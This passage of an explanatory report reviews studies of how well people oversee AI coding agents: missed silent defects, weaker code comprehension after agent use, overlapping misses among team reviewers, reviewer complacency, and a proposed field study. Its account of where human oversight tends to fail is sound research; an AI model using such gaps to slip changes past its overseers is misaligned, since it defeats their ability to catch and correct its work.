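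By the researchers' own count, people produced the evidence to expose a silent defect in 35 tasks and recognised the defect in 30 of them, so the researchers' conclusion that people never produced this evidence is too strong. Still, about two thirds of the failures came from people who ran no test aimed at a particular problem. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so recording only whether people checked would have shown almost no difference between success and failure.

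Confidence was just as uninformative. In 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful when compared across the same person's tasks. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking, on average, 0.93 points more thorough in the task where they caught the defect.

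Smart glasses recorded where people looked, and a watch recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither set of measures differed reliably between tasks where people fixed the defect and tasks where they missed it. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took longer (10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8), but some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

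The 39% applies only to these defects. People caught the refund defect in 75% of attempts but caught a timetable defect, which merged back-to-back classes, in only 8%. The experiment also changed how people behaved. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". The 28% is probably closer to ordinary work, where nobody tells people what they missed.

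A visible failure may also make people briefly more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so a larger study is needed to confirm the drop.

### Finishing the work without understanding it

A person can accept an agent's correct work and still know little about it. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web page with a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half the students had an agent that edited their code and showed each edit as a diff. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

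The students had up to 50 minutes and didn't know that a test would follow. They then answered up to 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the extracts that some questions included. A language model wrote the questions from each student's code, and the researchers checked samples for errors.

| Type of question | Agent | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% |
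| Which of these two equivalent pieces of code is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this piece of code changed? | 74% | 75% |

Students with the agent finished the game faster and met more of its requirements, but they scored significantly lower on the first three types of question. When asked to pick their own code from two versions, they did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

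That is the widest gap in the table, but it may matter least to someone overseeing an agent. People recognise a line more easily if they typed it themselves, and the two versions did the same thing. The gap in knowing what the code was for is more worrying. The questions about what would happen if the code changed come closest to testing whether people understand consequences, and the groups scored about the same on them. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people can learn how a page behaves without knowing its code.

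The students then had 20 minutes to add features to their own game, such as a reset button, and everyone had only the chatbot. Those who had used the agent started with better code but did not do significantly better. The estimated difference was 4 percentage points in their favour (95% confidence interval −16 to 24). In a statistical model, better starting code added about 18 points and weaker comprehension took away about 20, which suggests that the two effects cancelled out. These two estimates are less certain than the overall comparison because the researchers couldn't randomly assign students' level of comprehension. The results fit the claim that the agent left students poorly prepared to extend their code, but they don't show that students would have extended it better after using the chatbot.

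Students who put less effort into using the agent also understood less. Those who accepted edits by sending another prompt averaged 62% on the questions, while those who accepted changes file by file averaged 78%. The groups had only six and seven students, and the file-by-file group had also scored higher on an earlier programming quiz. The pattern remained when Balepur and colleagues adjusted for quiz scores, but students who understood the code better may have found it easier to review.

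In this study, students who said they understood their code tended to score higher on the questions, which seems to conflict with the misplaced confidence in *Looks Fine to Me*. The results may differ because people had to judge different things. A student can tell that she hasn't read some of her code, but to judge whether code meets every requirement, she has to allow for defects she hasn't seen. If so, asking the shop's owners whether they could explain last night's changes would be more useful than asking whether those changes look right.

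### What a team notices together

Suppose three people each notice 60% of an agent's changes. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a change is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so together they notice about 94% of the changes. But if all three read the same summary and miss whatever it leaves out, together they still notice only 60%.

| | Independent misses | The same misses |
|---|---|---|
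| At least one person notices | 94% | 60% |
| All three notice | 22% | 60% |
| The person responsible notices | 60% | 60% |

The 94% is therefore weak evidence of whether the right person knows. If the colleague who answers customers notices the new refund limit, the bookkeeper benefits only if he tells her. Moens and colleagues make a related distinction between team awareness, which combines what all the members know, and shared awareness, which is what they know in common. A summary that everyone reads can increase shared awareness while narrowing team awareness.

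Most teams fall somewhere between these extremes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the general formula for two checks:

Chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Suppose two people each miss 40% of an agent's changes. If their misses are independent, both miss 16% of the changes, so together they notice 84%. But if the second person misses 70% of the changes the first missed, both miss 28% (0.4 × 0.7), and together they notice only 72%. To measure this overlap, researchers have to record which changes each person missed, because it can't be calculated from each person's average score.

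People may also check less carefully when they know someone else is checking. Cymek describes an experiment in which people looked for errors in a document, either alone or after a partner. The second person spent less time on the document and missed more errors when the partner had been highly reliable, but not when the partner had been less reliable. In another experiment, pairs of people monitored an automated chemical plant, and together they did not check a significantly larger share of its decisions than one person did alone.

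Cymek's own experiments suggest that seeing what the first person found can affect how much effort the second person makes. Participants searched images for rare targets, as in mammography. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks spent significantly less time searching, though they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. There was no sign that second inspectors made less effort when they couldn't see the marks. In both experiments, pairs found more than people working alone. At the shop, a colleague could review the returns page before seeing whether the website owner had approved it.

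The people in these experiments were checking a document, a plant or a set of images for errors, not keeping up with an agent's changes while doing other work. The results therefore suggest what to measure in a team, but they don't show what those measurements would be.

### Measuring noticing in a working team

The experiments with coding agents are even further from a team's situation. Balepur and colleagues studied students, and the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were aged 19 to 35 and working on small exercises. Each person checked work they had requested minutes earlier and knew where to find it. No participant had to notice what a colleague's agent had changed overnight, or find out that an agent had sent an email or changed a payment setting. The studies don't show whether experienced teams would do better because they know their material or worse because they have other things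 to do.

A field study could follow 24 teams of three to five people who already use agents on shared material. Over eight weeks, each team would have only the agents' closing reports in some weeks and the reports plus an activity feed in others, in random order. The researchers would use the action logs to determine what the agents had changed. An expert in the team's field, who wouldn't know which display the team had that week, would mark the changes that mattered and whose job each one affected.

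Twice a week, at a random time during working hours, each member would get six short questions to answer without looking anything up. Three would be about real changes and three about plausible changes that never happened. Whenever someone said a change had happened, the next questions would ask what it was and what followed from it. A last question would ask how up to date they felt. Members would answer separately so the researchers could see which changes they all missed.

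With an average of four people per team, this would produce 24 × 4 × 2 × 8 × 6 = 9,216 answers. Colleagues see the same material and talk to each other, so their answers wouldn't be independent. The precision of the comparison between displays would therefore depend mainly on the number of teams, which is 24.

The main result would be the share of consequential changes that the person responsible could describe within one working day. The researchers would also calculate d′ for each display and compare the share of changes that at least one team member noticed with the share expected if misses were independent. If the feed helped each person notice more changes but the team as a whole noticed no more, people would probably be learning about the same changes from the same entries. If people only felt more up to date, the feed would resemble Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' interface, which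 made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted but hardly more accurate.

The questions would make people pay more attention, so some teams should go without them until the last week. Researchers could assess those teams with a method that *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) recommends for measuring awareness while a team is at work, which is to put an obstacle in the team's way and observe how the members notice it and deal with it together. If the shop's owners agreed in advance, a researcher could pose as a customer who ordered 20 days ago, before the refund period changed, and ask why no refund has arrived. To answer correctly, the colleague who reads the message would need to know about the new limit or ask the bookkeeper, who would need to know that it shouldn't apply to old orders.
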